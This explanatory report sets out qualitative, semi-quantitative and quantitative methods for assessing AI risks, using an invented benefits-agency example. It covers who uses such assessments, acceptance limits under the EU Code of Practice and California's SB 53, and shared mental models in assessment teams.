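# Qualitative and quantitative methods for mapping and assessing the risks of AI systems

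## What an AI risk assessment produces, and the forms its answer can take

An AI risk assessment is an organised attempt to work out what harm an AI system could do, how likely that harm is and how bad it would be. Companies that build AI models carry out these assessments, as do businesses and public bodies that use the models, usually to decide whether to release a model, buy a system, add a safeguard or cancel a project. Most of the methods come from older fields such as nuclear engineering and computer security, and they produce different kinds of answer. The answer may be a reasoned paragraph, a fixed category such as "high risk", a score out of 25, or an estimate of the probability of harm and its cost in money.

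In an invented example, a public agency plans to have a language model, a program that writes text on instruction, draft 200,000 letters a year to benefit claimants. The letters tell claimants what they will receive, what evidence they must send and by what date. A caseworker checks every draft before it goes out. The risk is that the caseworker misses an error and a claimant loses money, for instance because the letter gave too late a date and she missed the real deadline.

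### Hazard, harm and risk

Aven, Ben-Haim and colleagues (2018) concluded from earlier failures that specialists could not realistically agree on one set of definitions, and their *Society for Risk Analysis Glossary* lists seven definitions of risk. The differences matter less in work on AI than this suggests. A hazard is a source of possible harm, such as a model capability, a defect or a way of using the system. In the agency's plan, the hazard is the model's tendency to misstate a rule in confident prose. Harm is the resulting damage to people, property, rights or institutions, which in this case is the lost money. Severity is the size of the harm, and likelihood is how probable it is. A risk is a possible harm described by what could happen, how likely it is and how bad it would be.

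*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) gives the best-known account of how hazard and risk differ. The ocean is a hazard, and crossing it carries a great risk in a rowboat but a small one on the liner Queen Elizabeth. The paper defines risk roughly as hazard divided by safeguards, so more safeguards can make a risk as small as one likes but never zero. The caseworker's check is one of the agency's safeguards.

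Kaplan and Garrick then reduced risk analysis to three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? Each answer to the first question is a scenario, and each scenario gets a probability and a measure of damage. They define risk as the complete list of these triplets. A short version for the agency might look like this.

| What can happen | How likely in a year | Consequence |
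|---|---|---|
| Scattered errors slip past the check | Almost certain | About 200 claimants lose £150 each |
| An update to the model puts the same wrong rule into every letter about one benefit, and caseworkers miss it | 1% | 20,000 claimants lose £150 each |
| Something nobody has thought of | Unknown | Unknown |

The first two lines have the same expected loss (probability multiplied by damage), £30,000 a year, but they are plainly different risks. A complaints desk could deal with the first, while the second would be an emergency with £3 million in losses. For this reason Kaplan and Garrick objected to the common formula "probability times consequence" and preferred "probability and consequence". They proposed showing the full range of outcomes as a curve that gives, for each level of damage, the probability of at least that much. Aven and colleagues likewise consider expected loss informative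 only for large populations and for the risk to an individual.

The last line of the table is a category for every scenario the analyst left out. Kaplan and Garrick proposed it in reply to critics of the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 American analysis of nuclear accidents, who had argued that nobody should trust the result because no list of scenarios is ever complete. The analyst gives this category a probability like any other, and always has some evidence for estimating it, namely that nothing in the category has happened yet.

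A likelihood also needs an event and a period, and careless assessments often lack one of these. The *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ties likelihood to a stated time frame, such as the next six months or the next year. Choosing the event is harder. In *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) point out that even a 40% chance of rain has more than one reading. In the agency's case, the chance that any one letter costs a claimant money is about one in a thousand, which looks reassuring, but the chance that at least one letter does so during the year is almost 100%.

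### From the list to the decision

*The Orange Book*, the British government's guide to managing risk, separates three steps. Identification produces the list of risks. Analysis works out the nature and level of each one. Evaluation compares that level with the amount of risk the organisation is willing to take, which the guide calls its risk appetite. These steps are jobs for different people. An analyst can estimate that 200 claimants a year will lose money, but whoever is accountable for the agency must decide whether 200 is too many.

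That person can't settle it by looking at the 200 alone, either. Kaplan and Garrick argued that no risk is acceptable in isolation, because a sensible person takes a risk only for the benefits that come with it, and refuses even then if the same benefits are available at less risk. If caseworkers who write the letters unaided already send out 300 harmful ones a year, 200 is an improvement. But if, with the same model, a second check on the riskiest letters would bring the number down to 50 at little cost, 200 is too many.

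### One risk in three forms

The analysis in the middle can take several forms. A qualitative assessment states its conclusion in words and reasons, without numbers that carry any calculation:

> Caseworkers will sometimes approve wrong letters, because they have little time for each draft and the drafts read well even when they misstate a rule. Most claimants will get their money back if they complain, but those who find it hard to complain may not. The risk is serious enough that a second person should check every letter that cuts or stops a payment.

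A reader can follow the argument in a prose assessment and see where to disagree with it, but an assessor with different experience might write a different assessment of the same system. NIST advises assessors to define their terms clearly and give reasons for each judgement, which makes the judgements easier for others to reproduce.

A semi-quantitative assessment puts judgements on ordered scales or in bands and combines them by rule. British public bodies have a current model for this in the *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026). Assessors score likelihood from 1 (under 5%) to 5 (over 80%) and impact from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), and multiply the two:

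> Likelihood that some claimant loses money during the year: 5. Impact: 2. Risk score: 10 out of 25.

This is quick, and it lets the agency rank the risk against its others, often on a grid called a risk matrix. But the score of 10 has no meaning outside the scheme, so the agency can't budget as if it were twice the risk of a 5. The score also depends on which event is assessed. An assessor who scored the single letter would enter a likelihood of 1 and get 2 out of 25.

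Sources differ on where qualitative methods end and semi-quantitative ones begin. NIST counts levels such as low, moderate and high as qualitative because they are not numbers. But once a rule combines one level with another, they work just like scores, and it makes more sense to class them with the semi-quantitative methods. A fixed category is a similar kind of result, in which set rules use facts about the system to assign it to a category defined in advance, such as a tier in a regulation.

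A quantitative assessment estimates probability or frequency, and harm, in real units:

> About 200 claimants a year will lose money because of a wrong letter that passed the check. We are 90% confident that the number lies between 60 and 600. The average loss is about £150.

These figures still make sense outside the document. The agency can compare £30,000 a year with the salary of an extra checker, and at the end of the year it can count the cases to check the estimate. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives several such reasons to quantify AI risks at least in part, including that numbers are easier to break into components and to test against data. The paper does not claim that numbers are more accurate. People give figures too much weight, especially precise-looking ones, and a figure is only as reliable as the assumptions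 behind it.

They also warn against treating a capability score as a measure of risk, which is an easy mistake to make with AI. Suppose the agency's model answers 97% of questions correctly on a test of benefit rules. That score is one input to an assessment, but it doesn't show how the model's errors would affect claimants and caseworkers, or how much money they would cost.

Some harms fit the third form badly. The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity, which seems to call for calculation. But it covers harms to fundamental rights, and Gasiola and colleagues report that some legal scholars consider measuring the value of a right a contradiction in terms. Gasiola and colleagues disagree, and think calculation is compatible with rights if severity comes first. Putting a number on these harms is still difficult.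 For example, if a letter wrongly tells a claimant that she cannot appeal, she may lose £150, but that sum leaves out most of what is wrong with the letter.

An assessor can use more than one form. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessments* (Piorkowski, Hind and Richards, 2022) compares the assessor to a doctor who asks how a patient feels, takes a pulse and orders blood tests. The conversation is broad and may reveal a problem that no standard test would have covered, while the tests are narrow but allow comparison between patients. What the doctor learns from either can be a reason to return to the other.

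### Ignorance and chance

The agency's estimate ranges from 60 to 600 mostly because nobody yet knows how often the model will misstate a rule or how many of its mistakes the caseworkers will catch. Uncertainty from lack of knowledge is called epistemic uncertainty. It differs from chance variation, which the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) illustrates with a coin flip, since one can know everything about the coin and still not know how it will land. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* that more knowledge can reduce or even remove epistemic uncertainty but can never entirely remove chance variation.

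The distinction helps an agency decide where to direct its effort. If it knew for certain that one letter in a thousand causes a loss, and that errors occur independently, the yearly count would still vary by chance, but it would fall between about 172 and 228 in nineteen years out of twenty. That range is much narrower than 60 to 600, so finding out the rate would be worthwhile. If a second team rechecked 20,000 letters and found twenty harmful errors, both 60 and 600 would become very implausible.

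The estimate also contains two kinds of number. "One letter in a thousand" is a frequency, which repeated trials would reveal, while "90% confident" states how sure the assessors are. Kaplan and Garrick used the word probability only for the second kind and explained it with a basket of 1,000 numbered coupons. Giving an event a probability of 0.632 means being exactly as confident of it as of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or less while blindfolded. Probabilities in this sense can apply to events that will happen once or never.

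A probability can also be given as a range when the evaluator's knowledge is imprecise. Wilson and colleagues suggest that an evaluator who cannot honestly say that a model has a 40% chance of giving inaccurate information might say the chance is between 25% and 50%, and then state how strong the knowledge behind that range is. An assessment based on weak knowledge can still be a good one, because a careful team with little data may do better work than a careless team with plenty.

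### Why AI strains methods built on failure records

Kaplan and Garrick's worked example was an unplanned turbine shutdown, or trip, at a particular power plant. The analyst has general knowledge of the turbine's design, a count of trips over the plant's years of operation, and the records of similar turbines elsewhere. The analyst combines these into an estimate using Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability when new evidence comes in.

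For the letter-drafting system, the equivalents are weak or missing. Developers build a language model by fitting billions of internal values to data rather than by assembling parts whose function they understand, so they have no blueprint from which to predict its errors, as Touzet and colleagues stress. The agency has no record of its own until launch, and when the supplier later updates the model, last year's letters become evidence about a somewhat different system. The *AI Risk Management Toolkit* warns departments that historical data are lacking and that there is no "final version" to validate against. A short record also weakens the argument about scenarios nobody has thought of, because the absence of such events is good evidence after decades of operation but poor evidence after four months.

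The range of uses is another difficulty. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop of 22 experts, reports that nuclear and aerospace engineers can usually specify in advance how a system might fail. A general-purpose model works in open-ended settings, and its failures can look like successes. The agency's task is comparatively easy because it knows what a correct letter contains. The developer of the underlying model has to consider every use anyone might find for it, including hostile ones, and attackers learn from each failed attempt.

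How much harm an error does depends on the people around the system, so testing the model alone cannot measure it. One claimant phones the agency and gets the mistake corrected in ten minutes, while another trusts the letter and falls behind on rent. A caseworker who has read forty good drafts in a row may skim the next one and miss an error in it.

The problem is worse for the most capable models, because their capabilities change faster than evidence about their risks arrives. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with guidance from over 100 experts, calls this the "evidence dilemma": governments may entrench ineffective measures if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers to use "state of the art" risk modelling, but Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on what that is.

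Assessors can estimate probabilities even when they have little data. Kaplan and Garrick argued that statistics is for handling data and probability is for handling the lack of it, so someone short of data has to use probability. This is a fair answer to anyone who says a probability cannot be stated, but a weaker one to anyone who doubts that the stated probability deserves trust. With AI, that second doubt is harder to settle.

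Anyone who assesses an AI system has to choose what form the answer should take. The main advantage of words is that assessors can explain their reasoning and describe harms that have no unit of measurement, without suggesting they know more than they do. Numbers are useful mainly because people can compare them with a cost, a limit or another risk, and later with what happened.

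## Deciding who will use the assessment and what it must settle

Before choosing between words, scores and numbers, an assessor needs to know who will read the result and what that reader has to decide. Otherwise, the agency with the letter-drafting model could spend months on an assessment nobody can use. For example, an estimated loss of £30,000 a year is no help to a manager who needs to know which letters need a second check, and a list of forty ways a letter can go wrong does little for a board that has to approve a budget.

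### Five users and their decisions

The people who build or install a system use an assessment to decide what to test and which safeguard to add next. The British government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* assigns this work to a mixed team, ideally led by an AI governance officer. The other roles include data teams, security staff, lawyers, AI practitioners such as machine learning engineers, and "business domain experts", who at the agency would be people who know the benefit rules. Each of them knows one part of the system well but may know little about AI risk in general.

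In *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses*, Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues (2025) required that their method explain the risks of a foundation model (a general-purpose model on which many products rest) as it identifies them, because the people using the method may have only a limited understanding of those risks. The IBM researchers asked a panel of five specialists when each of five risks might matter, and turned the resulting 14 conditions into questions. A product owner with no data science background can answer the first set, about what the system is for and who will use it. The later sets, about the model's documentation and test results, need a data scientist. The answers produce a list of "potential risks" that someone still has to review. The researchers illustrated the design with an imaginary chatbot for a visitor centre and reported no trial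 with real teams, so the usability requirement is sensible but untested.

An assessment is most useful to a project team when it describes specific risks in words, with the cause of each and the name of the person who will deal with it. Scores can help the team rank the risks, but a score such as 10 out of 25 doesn't identify what to fix.

Senior leaders decide whether to launch and how much to spend on making the launch safer. They know the budget and the organisation's other risks, but most can't judge a test of a language model. They need likelihood and harm in units they already work with, such as 60 to 600 claimants a year at about £150 each, and a sentence or two on where the estimate comes from. In a company that develops advanced models, several people share this job. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026; GPAI stands for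 general-purpose AI) describes four responsibilities that such a company has to assign: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Someone who owns a risk wants to know what to do about it, while someone who provides assurance wants evidence that the others have done their work.

A regulator has to judge whether a company has met its obligations, and whether one company's "moderate" means the same as another's. Its staff may be technically strong, but there are rarely enough of them. The experts who chaired the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the EU's Code of Practice that covers the most advanced models, wanted 100 people in the Commission's AI safety unit. Comparison is hard even for experts. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, an October 2026 report from the research organisation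 GovAI, describes assessments that differ in method, baseline and format. It recommends a standard way to report uplift, which is how much people's access to a model increases a risk. A standard format may not be enough. Martino Lena (2026) points out in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that companies also decide what "safe" means and when to stop testing, and that they don't have to disclose these as decisions. A regulator can work with words, scores or numbers as long as every company uses the same definitions and records its judgement calls.

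Outside evaluators, such as independent testing groups, have to decide whether the company's conclusion holds. They often know more about testing than the regulator but less about the system than its developers. They need access to the model and a conclusion specific enough that testing could show it to be wrong. Under the EU Code, developers normally give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards, and usually cannot delay publication of the findings for more than 30 business days.

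A claimant who receives one of the agency's letters has to decide whether to trust it. She may know nothing about AI, but she knows her own circumstances better than the caseworker does. The toolkit's "end users" include members of the public who use AI products to get a service, but this describes her badly because she never uses the model herself. She needs a plain statement that about one letter in a thousand costs someone money, that the usual mistake is a wrong date, and that she can complain at a given address. Claimants also have a stake in how many letters that cost people money the agency tolerates. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that organisations have few systematic methods for involving affected people at the planning stage and underuse those they have.

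### Why the limit comes before the analysis

Most of these decisions depend on an acceptance criterion, the rule that sets how much risk the organisation may take. Ziosi and colleagues place it in the planning stage, before anyone analyses a risk. One reason is that teams are tempted to accept whatever risk they find once they have invested in a system. Suppose the agency has spent eight months and £2 million on its system and then learns that 200 claimants a year will lose money. Most teams would decide that 200 is acceptable. If the board had written down a limit of 100 at the start, the agency would have to delay the launch. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, likewise values criteria fixed in advance because they keep AI developers from adjusting their risk tolerance just before a release.

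The analyst can also use the limit to decide how much work to do. If the agency's limit is 1,000 claimants a year, its estimate of 60 to 600 is already good enough, and more research would waste money. If the limit is 100, the estimate doesn't show whether the true number exceeds it, and rechecking 20,000 letters becomes worthwhile.

An organisation new to AI may not know enough to choose a sensible limit, which is a reason to revise limits openly. Ziosi and colleagues raise a similar problem with objectives, because the most capable models change so much that developers may struggle to tell when they know enough to set any. Under the EU Code, a developer that updates its safety framework must record what changed and why, with a version number and a date, and give the regulator the full text. The regulator could then see, for example, that a limit was raised from 100 to 250 in the week the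 results came in.

### A limit in words, a capability or a number

The *AI Risk Management Toolkit* gives British government departments a model for setting limits in words. It has five levels of risk appetite (Averse, Minimal, Cautious, Open and Eager) and describes each level for every type of risk. Senior leaders choose the level, ideally with approval from the departmental board. A department that is Cautious about legal risk, for example, takes on only projects with "little chance of a successful legal challenge". Wording like this is easy to agree on and can cover harms that have no unit of measurement, such as a loss of public trust.

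An official could also easily read it in two ways, as applying to a single letter or to the whole year. Even the toolkit has a wording error, in its entry on people and the environment. An Averse department refuses projects with a "high chance" of harming people's well-being, while a Minimal department accepts only those with a "low chance". Taken literally, this means the Averse department, which is supposed to be more cautious, could accept a medium chance of harm that the Minimal department has to refuse. The toolkit does advise departments to make their levels measurable and to replace the sample wording with their own.

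A capability tier bases the limit on what a model can do. A developer might decide to withhold any model that can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen until it has much stronger safeguards. For the agency, the equivalent would be a minimum score on the test of benefit rules, perhaps 99%, when its model now gets 97%. Anyone who has the test can check the score before launch. But a better score doesn't guarantee less harm, because caseworkers may trust the better model more and check its letters less.

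Ziosi and colleagues report that in US aviation, the probability of failures that "would prevent continued safe flight and landing" should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. In a fleet that flies 50 million hours a year, a rate exactly at that limit would mean one such failure every 20 years. A single aircraft would need about 114,000 years in the air to reach a billion hours, so engineers calculate the probability from the failure rates of parts, which they know from tests and long service. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Between those limits, the operator has to show that it has reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

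The agency could use a numerical limit, since it can count its losses, but a single limit on expected loss would treat the scattered errors and the faulty update alike. It might instead set two limits: up to 100 losses in an ordinary year, and at most a 0.1% yearly chance of an error that affects more than 10,000 claimants. Its system exceeds both, with 200 losses in an ordinary year and a 1% yearly chance of such an error. Developers of the most capable models lack the records needed for such limits, which is probably why most of them rely on capability tiers.

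A limit can also be relative. European transport regulators require a new system to be at least as safe as the best existing one, and the agency would be doing something similar if it compared its 200 harmful letters with the 300 that unaided caseworkers send. This "marginal" approach is common among AI developers, but Ziosi and colleagues found no common baseline. Some developers compare a new model with human performance, some with their own previous model and some with a competitor's. If every developer accepts slightly more risk than the last model posed, total risk can rise substantially without anyone exceeding a limit.

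### What the EU Code of Practice asks for

The Code's safety chapter applies to "systemic" risks from the most advanced models. Developers must always assess four of these: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Three of the European Commission's measures affect the form an assessment's results take.

Under Measure 3.3, developers model each risk with methods that are "at least state-of-the-art", starting from scenarios they have already written. There is no consensus on what those methods are, so developers have considerable freedom in choosing them.

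Measure 3.4 requires an estimate of both the probability and the severity of harm, but it allows almost any format, so a developer can meet it without calculating anything. The examples are a rating such as "moderate" or "critical", a grid entry that pairs "unlikely" with "high", and a percentage range paired with a range of damage in euros.

The rules on limits in Measure 4.1 are stricter. For each systemic risk, the developer must define measurable tiers in terms of the model's capabilities, and may add other elements, including risk estimates. At least one tier must lie above the model's present level. A developer may use another kind of criterion only if tiers don't suit the risk, and never for the four risks it must always assess. It must also justify why its tiers keep the risk acceptable. If the risk isn't acceptable, Measure 4.2 requires the developer to hold back, restrict or withdraw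 the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

These requirements are only loosely connected. The developer must estimate probability and severity, but the tier that determines whether a risk is acceptable can be based on capability alone. The developer must consider the estimate when it applies the tier, but may choose how. CSET observes that developers also choose how much risk is acceptable. The timing rule is weaker than it looks, because a developer has until two weeks before it puts a model on the market to confirm its framework, including the tiers, and by then it will usually have seen most of the test results. A company with an older framework has less freedom, because it would have to explain any change.

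Measure 4.1 also requires a safety margin to allow for improvements in the model after the assessment, tests that did not reveal everything it can do, the past accuracy of similar assessments, and safeguards that people get around. If the tier begins at a test score of 60%, the developer might treat 50% as having reached it. With a rating of "moderate", about the only margin available is to treat it as "high", and nobody can say how large that margin is. This is a practical reason to prefer measurable quantities even where the Code accepts descriptions in words.

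### The harm figures in California's SB 53

California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, sets numerical thresholds that the EU Code leaves to developers, but only for harm. The law, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, the harm must also arise from a single incident, so ten separate incidents with 40 deaths each would fall outside the definition.

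California's law, which took effect on 1 January 2026, gives no figure for likelihood. One developer might call a 1% chance of such an incident material and another might not, and both could defend their reading. The figures the law does give determine which risks a company must address in its paperwork, but they don't limit the risk it may take. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists the main duties, which include publishing a safety framework and sharing assessments of catastrophic risk with the state.

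### The law at the end of 2026

Companies can choose whether to sign the EU Code, but they cannot opt out of the AI Act. Its obligations for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The Office can demand documents, test models and order corrections. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Companies that sign the Code can show compliance by following it. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta is not on the list and has to show compliance another way.

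The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), by late November the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they had changed their risk assessments after recent safety incidents. Uuk also reports on an open letter whose signatories complain that the strictest duties still depend on companies' own declarations and want the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

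According to the lawyers Massa, Grech and Scicluna, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus postponed several other key requirements of the Act to December 2027. From 2 December 2027, certain organisations that use high-risk AI systems will have to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they start using them. The Commission has published a draft template for this assessment. Organisations will send the results to a supervisory authority, but the people whose rights are at stake would still need a version written for them.

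The AI Office chairs a taskforce of the Code's signatories, and forecasting is one of the subjects it covers. The Code requires each developer to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier its models have reached so far. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it can draw on forecasts made jointly with other developers. At the taskforce's third meeting, members discussed combining companies' estimates into a single industry view, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*. A regulator could then plan around a shared date without learning any one company's schedule. But no joint forecast appears to be public yet, and CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026), which covers the meeting of 17 July, does not mention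 forecasts. At that meeting, members discussed clauses that let a developer go ahead because a competitor has already released something potentially unsafe, and the AI Office insisted that such clauses are only for exceptional circumstances.

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

Specialists disagree about whether limits for advanced models should be based on what a model can do or on how much harm it is likely to cause. A capability threshold triggers safeguards when the model reaches a certain level of ability, while a risk threshold triggers them when the estimated probability of a given harm is too high.

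The best argument for capability thresholds is that people can measure capabilities now. A developer can already test whether its model helps a novice with the steps of making a pathogen. To estimate the yearly risk of an attack, it would also need to know how many people want to attempt one, how many of them would use the model, how many would get past its safeguards, and how many would then succeed in the laboratory. If each of these four numbers spans a tenfold range, the resulting risk estimate could span a 10,000-fold range. A company that wants to release its model could choose the low end of each range and reach an acceptable figure without lying. Outsiders can rerun a capability test, but they have no comparable way to check estimates of what terrorists would do.

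Supporters of risk thresholds reply that harm is what everyone cares about, and that capability is only one of its causes. Ziosi and colleagues argue that capability thresholds mainly capture the possibility of harm and often leave out circumstances such as who the attackers are, which makes it hard to justify any particular safeguard as sufficient. Two models in the same capability tier can pose very different risks if one company sells to vetted laboratories and the other lets anyone download its model. Setting a tier also still involves guesswork, because whoever sets it must believe that models below it are safe enough, and that belief rests on assumptions about attackers and safeguards that may never be written down. Some harms, such as those to fundamental rights, may not show up in capability tests at all.

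A developer can combine the two kinds of threshold by deciding how much risk is acceptable, using a risk model to work out which capability would exceed that limit, and then testing for the capability. Ziosi and colleagues cite several proposals of this sort, and Measure 4.1 allows it. Whether the risk models are good enough is still disputed. A risk model with a 10,000-fold range can't place a threshold precisely, but it can show which assumption matters most and let others criticize the reasoning. That seems better than a tier with no stated reason, and for advanced AI models it is probably the most anyone can do at present. The agency, by contrast, can count its losses within a year, so it should set its limit in losses and use the AI model's test score as an early warning.

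The table below matches the five users to the forms of output that serve them.

| User | Decision | What to assume they know | Form of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project team | What to test, fix or guard against next | Their own part of the system, little about AI risk in general | Specific risks in words, with causes and owners; scores to order the list |
| Company leadership | Whether to launch, and what to spend on safeguards | Budgets and other risks, little about testing models | A range for likelihood and harm in real units, beside the limit set beforehand |
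| Regulator | Whether a company has met its obligations | The law and some technical matters, with little time for each company | Tiers and estimates in a standard format with common definitions, plus the reasons for going ahead |
| Outside evaluator | Whether the company's conclusion holds | Testing methods, little about the company's internal workings | A measurable tier or a numerical estimate, with its assumptions and evidence, and access to the model |
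| Affected public | Whether to rely on the system, object to it or seek redress | Their own circumstances, perhaps nothing about AI | Plain words with a simple frequency, and how to complain |

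## Getting the people involved to share one picture of the system and its risks

At the benefits agency, an engineer knows how the model gets the benefit rules, a caseworker knows how she and her colleagues check drafts, and a lawyer knows when a deadline binds a claimant. None of them can describe the whole path from a wrong letter to lost money, and each will probably fill the gaps with guesses. Before they describe a risk in words or numbers, they need a shared mental model, meaning that they understand the system and its risks similarly enough to work together.

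### Three drawings of one path to harm

Suppose the agency asks the three of them to draw, separately, how a letter could cost a claimant £150.

| Who draws | The path to harm | What they take for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | The model gets a deadline wrong, the caseworker misses it, and the claimant sends her evidence too late | The caseworker compares the date with the case file |
| Caseworker | The draft reads well, she is busy and skims it, a wrong amount slips through, and the claimant doesn't complain | The software copies the date from the case file |
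| Lawyer | The agency makes a decision, which starts the claimant's month to respond; the letter gives a later date, and she relies on it | Someone checks the date before the letter goes out |

Comparing the three drawings reveals gaps that are hard to see in any one of them. The engineer thinks the caseworker checks the date, and the caseworker thinks the software has already checked it, so nobody compares the date with the file. The lawyer's drawing shows that the month runs from the day of the decision, which helps the engineer find a cause of the wrong dates. The model has been counting from the day it writes the draft.

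The process lacks a check of the date, which the agency can add by having ordinary software calculate the deadline and insert it. Finding that caseworkers catch almost no wrong dates also affects the estimate of 60 to 600 losses a year. Engineers have more formal versions of these drawings, such as fault trees, but a pencil sketch is enough to find a gap like this one.

### What a team shares, and how researchers measure it

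The idea of a shared mental model comes from research on expert teams. *Measuring Shared Team Mental Models* (DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 2010) traces it to the psychologists Cannon-Bowers and Salas, who noticed around 1990 that such teams could coordinate without speaking. The two psychologists reasoned that team members must hold similar enough pictures of the task to predict what it required and what their colleagues would do next.

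According to *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, a team can share knowledge of its equipment, its task, its members' strengths and weaknesses, and how they work together. At the agency, these would include the model, the rules for checking a letter, the lawyer's expertise, and who has the authority to stop a letter.

Members can know different things as long as they know whom to ask, an arrangement psychologists call transactive memory. The engineer doesn't need to learn benefit law, but does need to know that the lawyer can say when the month begins.

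To measure a shared mental model, researchers first elicit each member's picture, for example by asking them to draw a concept map, sort cards into groups, or rate how closely pairs of items are connected. They then calculate how similar the pictures are. Suppose the engineer rates three pairs 7, 5 and 3 on a seven-point scale, and the caseworker rates the same pairs 5, 3 and 1. The correlation between their ratings is 1, because they put the pairs in the same order with the same spacing. But every rating differs by two points, which gives a Euclidean distance (the square root of the summed squared differences) of about 3.5. The experiment in *Adaptive Team Performance* used both measures because correlation captures the pattern of the answers but not how close they are.

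Researchers measure accuracy separately, by comparing each member's picture with an expert's. This works for a task with a known right method, but an AI assessment may have no expert whose picture should be the standard.

Findings about shared understanding depend on how it is measured. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus pooled 23 studies and found that only measures of how people organise their knowledge predicted how well teams worked together, although other measures also predicted the teams' results. A form asking each member to rate their understanding of the system from 1 to 5 would not have exposed the agency's problem with dates, because all three would have rated themselves highly.

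### How much it helps teams in general

The largest of these analyses of team performance, *The cognitive underpinnings of effective teamwork* (Mesmer-Magnus, Niler and colleagues, 2017), combined 128 studies of 4,943 teams. It found a correlation of 0.35 between performance and team cognition, which covers both shared mental models and transactive memory. If performance and team cognition both follow a bell curve, about 61% of teams with above-average cognition would also perform above average, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. The benefit is moderate and varies by setting, with the true correlation probably between 0.16 and 0.55 in most settings.

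| | Correlation with teamwork | Correlation with performance |
|---|---|---|
| Shared mental models | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| Knowing who knows what | 0.44 | 0.29 |

Here, "teamwork" means activities such as planning and coordination. The difference in the performance column calls for some caution, because the original 2010 analysis of 65 studies found the reverse, with 0.32 for shared models and 0.44 for knowing who knows what. Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues suggest that teams have become more specialised and dispersed since then, but warn that differences in how researchers measure the two may affect the comparison.

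Some of the overall correlation could arise because friendly, well-run teams both understand each other and do well. A model using only cohesion and teamwork accounted for about 12% of the differences in performance between teams. Adding team cognition raised that to about 17%, so team cognition seems to contribute something of its own.

These are correlations, and the influence probably runs in both directions. *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork* (DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 2010) describes a loop in which working together builds shared understanding, which guides later work. It also points out that people who rate a team's performance may be responding partly to signs that its members think alike.

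*Teamwork skills, shared mental models, and performance in simulated trauma teams* examined medical teams' behaviour instead of drawings, and treated offering information to colleagues as a sign of a shared mental model. A statistical model that included this behaviour explained 23% of the variation in performance, while the same model without it explained no significant amount. At the agency, the equivalent would be a caseworker mentioning, before anyone asks, that she never checks dates.

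### Finding out what people outside the team believe

Before the agency writes to claimants about the risk, it needs to know how they picture the system. *Risk Communication: A Mental Models Approach* (Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues, 2002) describes a method for this, which has a confusingly similar name. The method is meant to find the differences between what specialists and lay people believe, so that a message can address the ones that matter.

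Specialists first draw an influence diagram, which shows the factors that affect a risk, with arrows from each factor to the ones it influences. Researchers then interview lay people, starting with an open request such as "tell me about radon" to avoid suggesting answers, and later asking about specific parts of the diagram. They compare each interview with the diagram and note what the person left out, got wrong or added. A questionnaire for a larger group shows how common each belief is. The researchers then write a message that fills the important gaps, test it on readers and revise it.

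Radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground, was one of the early subjects. It decays within days, and better ventilation can solve the problem, but some of the people interviewed believed that it contaminates a house permanently. Someone who believes this has little reason to test for radon, since they think nothing could be done about a bad result. A leaflet that gave accurate figures on lung cancer but didn't address this belief could frighten such a reader without making them more likely to act.

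If the agency interviewed twenty claimants, it might learn that many never check the date because they assume the letter's author knows their case. It might also learn that some don't complain because they think a complaint will delay their next payment. That belief belongs in the specialists' diagram, where "the claimant complains" currently looks like a dependable safeguard. But the method normally uses the specialists' diagram as the standard, so an agency that applies it mechanically could record the claimants' fear as a mistake to correct and miss that it makes the safeguard less dependable.

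The method also needs specialists to agree on a diagram. Radon specialists largely did, but people who work on AI risk often don't even use the same terms.

### The MIT AI Risk Repository

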